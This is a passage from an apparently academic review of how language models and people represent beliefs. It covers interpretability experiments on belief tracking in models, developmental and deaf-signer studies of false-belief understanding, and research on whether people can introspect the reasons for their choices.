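A push shows that certain activations matter but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They wrote simple stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Nobody can see through either container. When the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the model works out the answer in four steps:

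1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the coffee's own label. This binds character, object and state.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model carries copies of their labels to the last token. An attention head finds the place in the story with matching labels and brings back the label "second drink".
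4. Another attention head uses this label to find the second drink and brings back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the last two steps a *lookback*. The model stores information where it may be useful later and retrieves it when a question makes it relevant.

The researchers tested this account with *interchange interventions*, in which they ran the model on two stories and copied activations from one run into the other. In one experiment, the second story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. The correct answer for this story was tea, its first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from this run into the run on the original story, where the correct answer was coffee.

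If these activations contain the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If they contain only the label "first drink", it should output "beer", the first drink in the original story, even though that answers neither question. In Llama-3-70B, copying activations from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying them from layers after 56 produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore seems to hold a label first and replace it with a word a few layers later. General disruption from the copying is unlikely to explain why the output changed to "beer" in particular.

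Another experiment tested label matching. When the researchers swapped the labels at the characters and containers in the story, the model's answer stayed the same, because the swap changed both the stored labels and the copies used to find them. When they also held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the copies changed, and the model gave the other drink.

So far, each question has been about what a character believes is in their own container. If the question is what Bob believes Carla's cup contains, the model should answer "unknown". But if the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer should be "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model forms a label for the sentence about who can see whom. When it processes the question, it uses a copy of this label to look back at that sentence and bring in information about Carla.

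They tested this by copying activations from a story in which one character can see the other into a story in which he cannot. Changing only the activations for the sentence about visibility altered the answer at layers 10 to 23. Changing only those for the question and answer tokens altered it after layer 31. Between these layers, neither change altered the answer alone, but the two together did, as expected if the model has to match two copies of a label. Further tests suggest that the model then retrieves Carla's label, which would let it look up what she did. This is less certain, because stories with only two characters cannot settle what it retrieves.

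The experiments used only stories that the models already answered correctly, so the success rates are evidence about how the models reach right answers and don't measure how often they do. Many smaller models could not do the task reliably.

Much of this mechanism would also work for questions unrelated to belief, such as who filled which container. Nobody in the stories about Bob and Carla is mistaken, and each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't. The stored link between a character, an object and its state closely resembles what Butterfill and Apperly call registration. The instructions also told the models that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, so the models didn't have to supply the principle that seeing leads to believing, which GPT-4 often failed to apply to transparent containers. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence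 of similar lookbacks in Llama-3-70B on BigToM stories, some of which involve false beliefs.

### A slot and a router

If a character is mistaken, a model has to keep the character's belief separate from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where this separation happens in Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. In a typical text, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. The model has to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true.

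In the simplest experiment, the model processes a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and is about to answer "blue". The researchers then run the model on a similar text in which the colour is red and copy one small part of its internal state into the first run. They change nothing else, and the answer becomes "red". The copied part, which Steele and colleagues call a *slot*, therefore holds the colour.

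They then tested whether the slot is reserved for beliefs. If so, a slot found with questions about Anna's belief should have no effect on answers about the cup's real colour. However, the same swap changed answers about reality 89 to 95 per cent as effectively as answers about belief in the Qwen and Mistral models, and 87 per cent as effectively in OLMo-2. The slot holds a colour without marking whether it is the real one or only what Anna believes.

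A separate component, the *router*, makes that distinction when the model reads the question. To find it, the researchers took part of the model's state from another text about somebody's belief, which concerned a different object and colour, such as a green hat. They inserted this part into a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour, red. In every case, the answer changed to "blue", the colour Anna believed the cup to be. It never changed to the colour from the other text, as it should have if the inserted part carried a colour. A corresponding router for reality changed answers about belief into answers about the facts, and neither router could do much of what the other did.

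In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the clause about belief or the clause about reality. But interventions showed that the slot controlling the answer does not separate belief from reality at that word, and that the router makes the selection at the question. The probe alone might therefore have misled a researcher into concluding that the model separates the two there.

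### What the model works out from seeing

The text stated Anna's belief, but people usually have to infer beliefs, so Steele and colleagues also used texts in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. In the models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions), a slot found with stated beliefs controlled inferred beliefs at least 74 per cent as well, and vice versa. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, control was weaker in one direction, at 47 per cent.

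When the text changed so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, about 99 per cent of the answers changed to match. Adding information about who could see what left stated beliefs unchanged in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. The 99 per cent figure comes from changing the story, not the model's activations, so it shows that the inferred belief depends on who sees what in the story, but not which parts of the model make the inference.

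This is relevant to the logical problem because a state that tracked only lines of sight would not respond in the same way to a plain statement of what somebody believes. However, the slot also holds facts about the world, so its response to both kinds of text isn't evidence of a state specific to belief. The router is the better candidate, but the router experiments used beliefs stated outright in the text, so they don't show whether the same router also selects beliefs that the model has inferred.

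The ability to answer such questions appeared between 3 and 7 billion parameters. Three models of about 3 billion were unreliable or tended to repeat the last colour mentioned, while three models of 7 billion succeeded whatever the order of events. This threshold depends partly on the prompt, since a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on the task about who saw whom when given four worked examples.

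These results are evidence against pure surface matching on items of this kind. The texts mention two colours in random order, so a model that repeats the last one will be wrong half the time. A router found using the word "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it does more than detect one word. The models must separate the value from whose view it represents, and they do so for different people, objects and colours.

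The router may still not represent belief as a mental state. In a companion paper, Steele and colleagues report the same arrangement for imaginary situations, fiction, pictures and the past, so the router may be a general way to separate facts from what is true only in a story or in somebody's opinion. It could still be part of a concept of belief, since people may also use a general ability, as three-year-olds' trouble with the old photograph suggests. But beliefs differ from pictures because a person acts on what she believes.

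### Whether the search finds the model's own mechanism

Steele and colleagues found the slot and routers by searching for the part of the model's state whose replacement best changes the answer. They warn that such a search, given enough freedom, can find a part that changes the answer when replaced but isn't the mechanism the model normally uses.

As precautions, the researchers restricted the search to simple linear combinations of activations, compared the results with those for randomly chosen parts, and tested each part on items they had not used to find it. They also relied on results that the search had not aimed for. For example, they searched for a part that changed answers about belief and found that it also changed answers about reality.

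The strongest control removed a router from the model during an ordinary run, without inserting anything from another text. Removing the belief router cut OLMo-2's accuracy on questions about belief from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell from 60 and 77 per cent to nearly zero. Removing the wrong router or a random part of the same size had little effect. These models therefore depend on the routers in ordinary runs.

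One control failed in the Qwen models. Inserting the belief component into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues think the inserted activations were slightly unlike any the model would normally produce at that point. The general objection applies less to the lookback results, because Prakash and colleagues got the same central effects when they copied all the activations at a token, without having to search for a special part of them.

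### Damaging heads and parameters

No independent replication of the slot and router seems to have appeared yet. The nearest result is in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on other models. The system tested Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on texts in which somebody's belief contradicts a fact the model learned in training. For example, the text might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, and the question is either where he thinks it is or where it really is.

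Setting one attention head's activations to zero reduced accuracy on questions about belief from 86 to 34 per cent, while accuracy on questions about the facts fell only from 78 to 71 per cent. Disabling three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts to 21 per cent but raised accuracy on beliefs to 100 per cent. Neither change much reduced the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

This supports the idea that models handle beliefs and facts separately, but the task was easier than the one about Carol. The text always stated what James believed, so the first head may copy an answer from the text while the others retrieve facts learned in training. Disabling the others would then leave only the copied answer, which would explain the perfect score on beliefs.

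Damaging a model can also reveal that an ability depends on something much more general. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for individual parameters that strongly affected performance on Kosinski's tasks, leaving out those most important for language in general. They then replaced these parameters' values with an average. Changing as little as 0.001 per cent of the parameters substantially lowered scores in some models. The average score fell from 62 to 49 per cent for Llama-3-8B and from 67 to 43 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, while changing random parameters had no such effect.

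These parameters affect how the models keep track of the positions of words, rather than forming a module for theory of mind. Changing them also made most of the models worse at repeating a text and at a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This fits the lookback account, because a model that can't find the right place in a story can't retrieve the information about Carla's cup. Jamba, which encodes position differently, did not get worse. The reported drops in performance are also somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried several amounts of damage on each model and reported the one that did the most harm.

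The damage affected some types of story differently, which the average scores don't show. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 88 to 96 per cent on stories about a mislabelled container, but fell from 41 to 17 per cent when the character could see inside an open container. Like the older models that Ullman tested, it had become more likely to attribute a false belief whether or not the character had one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average stayed at 38 per cent because a large gain on false-belief stories cancelled out losses on other stories.

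### Desires and actions

Steele and colleagues say that their items do not test whether a model predicts actions from beliefs. The main experiments on lookbacks don't test this either, because every question is about what a character believes. A model could pass all of these tests while treating a person's beliefs as having no effect on what she does.

Zhu and colleagues shifted Mistral's internal activity along directions they had found using questions about belief, and tested the effect on two other kinds of question. When Mistral had to predict what a mistaken character would do, its accuracy rose from 30 to 40 per cent. When it had to infer a character's belief from her action, accuracy rose from 22 to 38 per cent if she was mistaken, but fell from 91 to 73 per cent if she was right. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the transfer to other tasks as a sign that the represented beliefs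 affect behaviour. The interventions support this. They are also some evidence that Mistral uses the same representations to predict actions from beliefs and to infer beliefs from actions, since the same directions affected both. But the effects are modest, and a readiness to attribute false beliefs could account for part of them.

The directions that Zhu and colleagues found were also sensitive to words describing what a character wants, but the researchers changed only the model's representation of belief, not of desire. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) suggests how researchers might tell the two apart. It describes a belief as a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about the agent's past observations, and a desire as a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about the agent's actions. Researchers could use a probe to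 look for both, but only an intervention could show that they jointly produce a prediction.

Some studies have examined related states. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) concerns what a speaker intends to communicate, and according to its full title, models represent this intent more reliably than they act on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model's own beliefs and preferences, not ones it attributed to somebody else. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a gridworld described in text. Before the model began to reason, probes identified with perfect accuracy whether it had the key.

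Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's preferences from its moves, much as an inverse planner does. They found that inserting the reasoning from a different decision strongly changed the model's move, while editing its activations had limited influence. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still moved into it. Information that a probe can easily read may therefore have little effect on what a model does, at least when edited in the ways these researchers tried.

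No published experiment seems to have changed the desires a model attributes to someone else, or both beliefs and desires. The story of Jason and the two containers could be used for this. Suppose Jason likes only apples, and thinks the box beside him holds oranges and the basket across the room holds apples. The model should predict that he will go to the basket. If researchers replaced its representation of his taste with one from a story in which he likes only oranges, the prediction should change to the box. It should also change to the box if they swapped only his beliefs about what the containers hold. If they made both changes at once, the prediction should return to the basket. A model with a separate rule linking each state to an action would not be expected to produce that last result.

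## Studies of where the ability comes from: model size, text statistics and talk about minds

Language models get most of their information about people from text. Psychologists have long disputed how much language contributes to children's understanding of belief, and that dispute bears on whether text alone is enough for a learner to grasp that reasons explain behaviour.

### Sentences about what somebody thinks

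"Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" is true only if she baked it. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, use this contrast to explain what is special about *complements*, the clauses that follow verbs such as "say" and "think". A complement lets a speaker put a false statement inside a true one and so state exactly what somebody wrongly believes. A word such as "deluded" doesn't give the content of the delusion, which an observer needs to predict or explain what the person does.

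Three-year-olds misunderstand these sentences even when they don't have to work out anybody's thoughts. In one test, an experimenter tells the child that a woman said she found her slipper, but it was really a mouse, and then asks what the woman *said* she found. Three-year-olds answer "mouse", while four- and five-year-olds answer "slipper". Three-year-olds don't have this trouble with "Anna told him to play in the garden", where the clause after the verb can't be true or false.

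Children who understand complements also tend to pass false-belief tasks, a correlation found in English, German, Danish, Mandarin and American Sign Language. But children may need to understand false belief before they can make sense of sentences about it. Training studies can test which ability helps the other develop. In 2003, Lohmann and Tomasello trained children on sentences such as "she thinks that...". De Villiers and de Villiers describe a study in which Mandarin-speaking children practised complements with verbs of communication and then did better on false-belief reasoning. That result is striking because a child can check what somebody said, but not what they thought.

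De Villiers and de Villiers followed 258 children aged three to five for several months. At first, vocabulary, complement comprehension and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back an obvious response) all contributed to false-belief reasoning. By the third round of tests, complement comprehension made the largest direct contribution, although the other two had helped it develop.

Cantonese is an exception. It barely marks complements, and children learning it did poorly on the complement test even at six, but they did not seem to need to master complements before they could reason about false beliefs. Cantonese speakers still talk about what people think, so this is evidence against the importance of one grammatical form, not of language in general.

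### Deaf people with little access to language

Deaf children of hearing parents often have limited access to language but usually no other developmental problem. Researchers can therefore study them to separate the effects of language from those of growing up among people.

In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) studied deaf adolescents and adults in Nicaragua, where a new sign language had been developing since the 1970s. Some had learned an early, rudimentary form, and others a richer form with signs for "know" and "think". Over two years, the researchers recorded the participants' signs for mental states and gave them a false-belief task that needed very little language. In the pictures used for the task, as described by Scientific American, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses between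 a picture of the returning boy looking under the bed and one of him looking in the new place.

Signers of the richer language chose the first picture more often. National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* adds that the signers understood false beliefs better as they developed more sophisticated ways of referring to mental states. The participants were adolescents and adults, so immaturity or too little time spent watching other people cannot easily explain the failures.

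*Homesigners*, deaf adults who have never acquired a conventional language, are a more extreme case. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested homesigners with more than 25 years of life experience. They succeeded on tasks about what another person can see but showed limited understanding of false belief. Decades of watching people had not reliably taught them to predict what a mistaken person would do, even though they had beliefs and desires of their own to draw on. This is relevant to observer networks such as ToMnet, which also learn by watching.

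Having a language does not guarantee success either. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* compares homesigners with early Nicaraguan signers and hearing Spanish speakers who had little schooling. Some people in both comparison groups also failed the false-belief tasks, perhaps because they rarely used words for mental states or because schooling helps with such tests.

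*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, however, describes a study of deaf young adults in which neither sign-language ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted how well they reasoned about minds. The study used harder tests, though, including sarcasm and double bluff, and probably presented them in writing, so poor reading may have hidden a difference. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* warns against equating the two, and the homesigners' success at judging what others see supports this.

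### Infants who cannot yet speak

If infants attribute false beliefs before they can talk, the concept of false belief can't come from language. De Villiers and de Villiers describe three kinds of evidence that infants attribute such beliefs this early. In their second year or earlier, infants look longer when someone who didn't see an object move goes straight to its new location. They also look towards the place where a person with a false belief should search before the person searches. And very young children help a person differently if that person didn't see how something works.

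This evidence is now much less secure. Several laboratories have failed to replicate the findings, including the anticipatory looks discussed earlier, and other failures probably remain unpublished. One study found that infants' anticipatory looks at ten and a half months were related to their false-belief understanding at four and a half years, but it followed only 19 children. Other researchers have found no consistent relationship between these indirect measures and ordinary false-belief tasks in preschool children.

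Even a reliable result might show only that infants follow a behaviour rule or track registrations. The human evidence therefore suggests that language contributes to a mature understanding of false belief, but not that it supplies the whole concept. At about 18 months, children already understand that different people want different things, and they learn words for beliefs while living among people whose actions they can see.

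### Comparing text statistics with people

A language model allows a cleaner test of what can be learned from text, because it has none of this other experience. In 2023, Trott and colleagues compared a version of GPT-3 with 613 people on new false-belief passages. In one, David puts wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge while David either watches or is out buying snacks. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "David thinks the wine is in the". The researchers wrote 192 passages from 12 such scenarios, varying what the character saw, the final sentence and the order in which the locations appeared.

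GPT-3's answers depended on what the character had seen, but less than people's did. GPT-3 was only one model, its developer has since withdrawn it, and nobody outside the company could examine its training data. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* therefore repeats the comparison with 41 open-weight models from five families. Fourteen (34 per cent) gave reliably different answers depending on whether the character had seen the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4 per cent. The best model reached 74.5 per cent, roughly the same as GPT-3, while people scored 82.7 per cent.

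Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning and the amount of training text had no significant effect after controlling for size. The best models had 13 billion parameters, though, and outperformed some that were more than twice as large. Seven additional models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were all sensitive to what the character had seen, but none scored above 73.4 per cent.

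The researchers also tested whether text statistics could account for the human answers. They used each model's preference between the two locations to predict people's answers, then added whether the character had seen the move as a second predictor. This improved the predictions for all 41 models, which it would not have done if the models' preferences already reflected everything that people respond to. Even the model that best predicted people's answers explained only 26 per cent of the variation in those answers from passage to passage.

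Both people and models chose the old location more often when the final sentence was "John thinks the book is in the" than when it was "John looks for the book in the". Saying that John "thinks" something does not imply that it is true, and can hint that it is false. The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, but the effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any model. In these models, text statistics could therefore explain how people respond to the word "thinks", but not how strongly they respond to somebody's ignorance.

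This doesn't establish a limit on what models can learn from text. The sample left out the strongest commercial models, and GPT-4 had already answered Strachan and colleagues' false-belief stories almost perfectly. However, developers train such models on more than text prediction and disclose little about how, so the models' success is weaker evidence about what can be learned from text alone.

### When the ability appears in training

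Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the same passages to test copies of models saved at different points in training. They tested three OLMo 2 models, trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens, and four Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion. The Pythia models stayed at chance, even the one with 12 billion parameters, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, despite its trillions of training tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, and they did so late in training. A model seems to need both size and far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

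The table gives the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over training rather than measured at the end.

| Final sentence | David missed the move | David saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| "David thinks the wine is in the" | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| "David goes to get the wine from the" | 29.5% | 78.1% |

From these figures, changing the sentence appears to have affected the model's answers more than changing what David knew. When David had missed the move, the model preferred the old location 67.5 per cent of the time after "thinks" and 29.5 per cent after "goes to get", a difference of 38 points. Whether he had seen the move made a difference of about 18 points after "thinks" and 8 after "goes to get".

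An observer who explains David's action by his belief should give the same answer to both sentences. The comparison is slightly unfair, because David can only *get* the wine from where it really is, and a reader might take the sentence to describe a successful trip. By the end of the first stage of training, the model did slightly better than chance when David was mistaken and the sentence described his action. Later training on instructions and preferred answers improved its performance.

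Rivière and colleagues also found that the model learned to follow the events of a story before it learned to follow beliefs. It learned to report where the object was at the start and end earlier, and more accurately, than it learned to predict what the mistaken character would do, as one would expect if the model works out beliefs from events. The paper also describes concurrent work on OLMo 2, in which Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that general grammatical competence appears much earlier in training than success on the false-belief task, so such competence is evidently not enough for a model to pass it.

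But the model's answers about the events were partly incoherent. It correctly named Marta as the person who had moved the wine, but it also named her as the person who had first put it in the garage, which was David. When the sentence began "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model was more likely to continue with the garage than the fridge, although Marta had just moved the wine to the fridge herself. It made this mistake more often if *David* had missed the move. A model that inferred each person's belief from what that person had done and seen would be very unlikely to get Marta's wrong. This one seems to have learned to associate "thinks" with the old location in stories where somebody misses something.

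### Labels for mental states

Text still has an advantage over behaviour as a source of information about reasons. Somebody who only watches Maxi sees him go to the cupboard, but a reader may find a sentence such as "He went to the cupboard because he thought the chocolate was still there", which states what he believed and links that belief to his action. Rabinowitz and colleagues had to give ToMnet reports of the agents' beliefs before it could learn to predict those beliefs, whereas ordinary text is full of such reports.

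In the earlier example with objects A and B, the observer could not infer which object the agent wanted just from its step to the left. If somebody reports that the agent thinks A is on the left, the probability that it wants A rises from 0.5 to 0.88. A learner that receives many such reports can find out how beliefs, desires and actions are related without guessing both the belief and the desire at once.

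Words may also suggest which distinctions to look for. De Villiers and de Villiers note that mental states cannot be observed, so hearing a new word such as "think" or "forget" may prompt a child to ask what it refers to. Language models seem to group such words by role, since the router that Steele and colleagues found with "believes" also worked with "reckons".

The labels are unreliable, however. A guest who leaves a party early may say he has to get up in the morning when he is bored. People will write down the excuse more often than the real reason. Training to predict text rewards a model for producing what people would write, whether or not it is true. Fiction can reveal a character's real motive, but the author chose that motive to make sense to readers. As Davidson pointed out, people can also be sincerely wrong about why they acted.

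Words for mental states don't always describe mental states, either. Young children often say "I think it's a dog" to mean "maybe it's a dog". In one English study that de Villiers and de Villiers cite, four-year-olds' false-belief performance correlated with their understanding of sentences about what *somebody else* thinks, but not with their understanding of sentences about what "I" think. Hearing a word often is therefore not enough to learn its mental meaning if most of its uses have another purpose. The mistake about Marta shows that a model can learn how a word like "thinks" is usually used and still fail to use a person's situation to explain what she believes.

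### Inferring intent from experience

A learner that takes its concept of a reason entirely from what people say has no independent way to check what they say. To give it one, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) argue in *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that an agent should learn what words mean, and what people intend by them, from its own experience, instead of receiving fixed definitions or imitating text. (Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, is not the Jonathan Bennett who criticised the chimpanzee study.)

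Bennett and Maruyama's specification begins with pairs of a situation and a response. A task can be represented by listing every correct pair or by stating a rule that is true of exactly the correct pairs, much as the rules of chess can replace a list of all legal games. An agent with only the list can imitate, but it needs the rule to handle new situations and judge responses it has never met. From a limited set of examples, the agent should infer the weakest rule that reproduces them, meaning the one that assumes least beyond what the examples require. If the agent then pursues this rule as a goal, they call the rule its *intent*.

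The agent must also have a body, or at least sensors and something to act with, and drives similar to hunger and pain. It learns language because what people say helps it predict things that matter to it. For example, a hungry agent learns what a dinner bell means because the bell predicts food. The agent uses the same internal symbol when it does something and when it sees somebody else do it, so it can interpret another's action by working out which of its own goals would have led it to act that way. Bennett and Maruyama call this the mirror symbol hypothesis, after mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches the same act.

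This is a form of the simulation account and has the same weakness. An agent that feels something like hunger but doesn't mind noise may misread a person who opens the fridge to stop its alarm. Bennett and Maruyama accept that an agent needs drives and experiences comparable to a person's to infer intent correctly, and that such drives seem very difficult to build. They suggest that an agent without them could start from people's visible pain and pleasure and gradually improve its drives to match theirs.

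Preferring the weakest rule also can't always distinguish causes from mere correlations, although Bennett and Maruyama claim that it does. If two features always occur together in the examples, as distance and invisibility did in the ToMnet experiments, an agent can't tell from the examples alone which one is the cause. It would need to experiment, or to meet cases in which one feature occurs without the other.

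*Philosophical Specification* contains no experiment. A companion paper, Bennett and Maruyama's *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* (2021), mentions a prototype that solved string-prediction problems and binary addition as expected. These tasks test whether a program can find a general rule, but they don't involve drives, conversation or another agent's intent. Bennett's *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task* (2021) extends the theory to how such an agent could acquire natural language and model the intent of others with similar drives. Bianco and colleagues' gridworld network, which learned about other agents from records of its own planner, is closer to a test of the general idea. However, the planner searched for a target without anything like hunger, and the network learned no language.

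## Evidence from people on how agents come to explain themselves

Bennett and Maruyama's agent would interpret others by starting from its own drives. *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* discusses a story from the philosopher's 1956 London lectures in which interpreting others comes first. The people in the story can talk about objects and one another's behaviour, but they have no words for thoughts. One of them, Jones, wonders why people often act intelligently without saying anything. He proposes that inner episodes, rather like silent speech, cause both their words and their actions, and he calls these episodes thoughts.

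At first Jones's neighbours apply his theory to one another. When Dick picks up an umbrella, Tom concludes that Dick thinks it will rain. Dick can draw the same conclusion about himself from the same evidence. Jones then trains Dick to say "I think it will rain" without checking his own behaviour. He approves of the report when Dick's behaviour fits it and disapproves when it doesn't.

By the end, Dick has *privileged access*, information about his own states that an outside observer of his behaviour lacks. Sellars meant the story to show that a concept could begin as part of a theory about other people and later be used to report directly on oneself. He did not offer it as history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* calls his theory of thinking "proto-functionalist", because it anticipates the view that a state is a thought because of what it does.

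However, when Jones trains Dick, he can correct a report only if Dick's behaviour contradicts it. If Dick picked up the umbrella to return it to a friend but says that he expects rain, Jones may well approve this false explanation.

### One theory or two mechanisms

In *How we know our minds* (1993), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that children use the same theory of mind for themselves and for others. Her main evidence was that many three-year-olds have as much trouble with their own recent beliefs as with other people's, as in the Smarties task, although looking inward should make their own easier to report. At about four, they start to treat the mind as something that represents the world, sometimes wrongly, and they get better at both. Gopnik argued that adults only seem to perceive their own minds directly, much as an experienced chess player seems to see that a king is in danger.

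A child who has seen the pencil no longer believes that the tube holds sweets, so she can't find that belief by looking inward. She might have had direct access to it a minute earlier and then forgotten it. Gopnik and Slaughter had partly answered this objection in 1991, when they found that three-year-olds were much better at remembering what they had just pretended or imagined than what they had believed. A general memory failure would have affected all of these. But the result concerns past beliefs, so it doesn't show how children know their present ones.

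Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, extended the claim to adults' present beliefs and desires. He thinks people know these by turning their ability to read other minds on themselves. They have direct access to what they see, feel and imagine, including their inner speech, but they must interpret it to find out what they believe or want. They do this so fast that they don't notice it. On this account, a man at the fridge has more evidence about himself than an onlooker does, since he can feel his stomach and hear himself silently say "lunch", but he works out that he wants to eat in the same way the onlooker does. Carruthers thought the developmental data could not settle the question, so he did not rest his case on children.

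Nichols and Stich, in *Reading One's Own Mind*, separate *detecting* a mental state from *reasoning* about it. They propose that people detect their own beliefs with a simple mechanism that needs no theory of mind: it takes a belief such as "it is raining" and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". On their account, people use a different mechanism to predict or explain what somebody will do because of a belief. Alvin Goldman also defended direct access, and in 1993 he suggested that people recognise their mental states by how they feel. He combined this with a simulation account, in which people first identify their own states and then attribute similar ones to others, the reverse of Jones's order.

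These accounts differ most clearly over a person who believes one thing but whose circumstances and behaviour suggest a different belief. Carruthers expects such a person to misreport the belief, while Nichols and Stich expect an accurate report. On both accounts, people can be wrong about *why* they acted, because explaining an action takes reasoning. Most of the famous experiments asked people for explanations, so they are better evidence about self-explanation than about whether people can detect their own beliefs.

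### Reasons for choosing identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two surveys in shops that asked passers-by to pick the best of four garments. In one, 378 people judged four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The researchers tried to influence the choices with smells, which didn't work, but people strongly favoured whatever was on the right, preferring the right-most stockings to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

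Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly make someone choose as they did. A stocking's weave is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. If so, observers who know only the general circumstances should give the same explanations as the people who made the choice.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this with women who read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant in four respects and estimated how much each fact had influenced them. Observers who had not seen the file estimated how much each fact would influence them. The researchers measured the actual effect of each fact by comparing the judgements of readers who had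 been given it with those of readers who hadn't.

| Judgement | Correlation between readers' and observers' estimates | Correlation between readers' estimates and the true effects |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she is | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much the reader likes her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers correctly identified what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but so did the observers, whose estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.98. Everybody knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter criterion of awareness, that a person's report must be more accurate than that of an observer who knows the general circumstances. This criterion is also a good test of privileged access.

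Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge of what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan, and that this sometimes helps them explain themselves better than others can. They denied only that people can observe the process by which these lead to a choice. For example, someone who enjoyed a party may say that he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that he had asked himself why people generally enjoy parties and then quickly checked that his worst enemies weren't present.

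### What the stockings left open

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, revived Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that the shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the one before. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would always lead to the right-most pair. If so, the shoppers were correct to say that they had chosen by quality and to deny that they had chosen by position. Newell and Shanks compare them with somebody who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, since nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

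This makes the denials about position reasonable, but the shoppers were still wrong to believe that one pair was better than the others. In a commentary on Newell and Shanks, a philosopher asks why the shoppers didn't report such a rule if they were following it, and suggests that the experiment invited them to make something up. No pair was better, so any feature they named would be the wrong answer. Testing introspection this way is like testing colour vision in dim light, and people might do much better when they have a reason for their choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that critics of introspection have confused a decision process with its causes. A shopper may be able to introspect her comparison of the stockings without knowing what caused its result.

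The study of the job applicant has a different problem. Each correlation in the table compares five pairs of averages, one for each fact, so it can't show whether readers who were more influenced by the coffee than others also reported more influence. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged a related limit in another of their studies, in which students who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" together were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, memorising the words raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. About half of the students who gave that answer would therefore have given it anyway, and one who explained the choice by saying "my mother uses Tide" may have been right.

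### Explaining a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving a false explanation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

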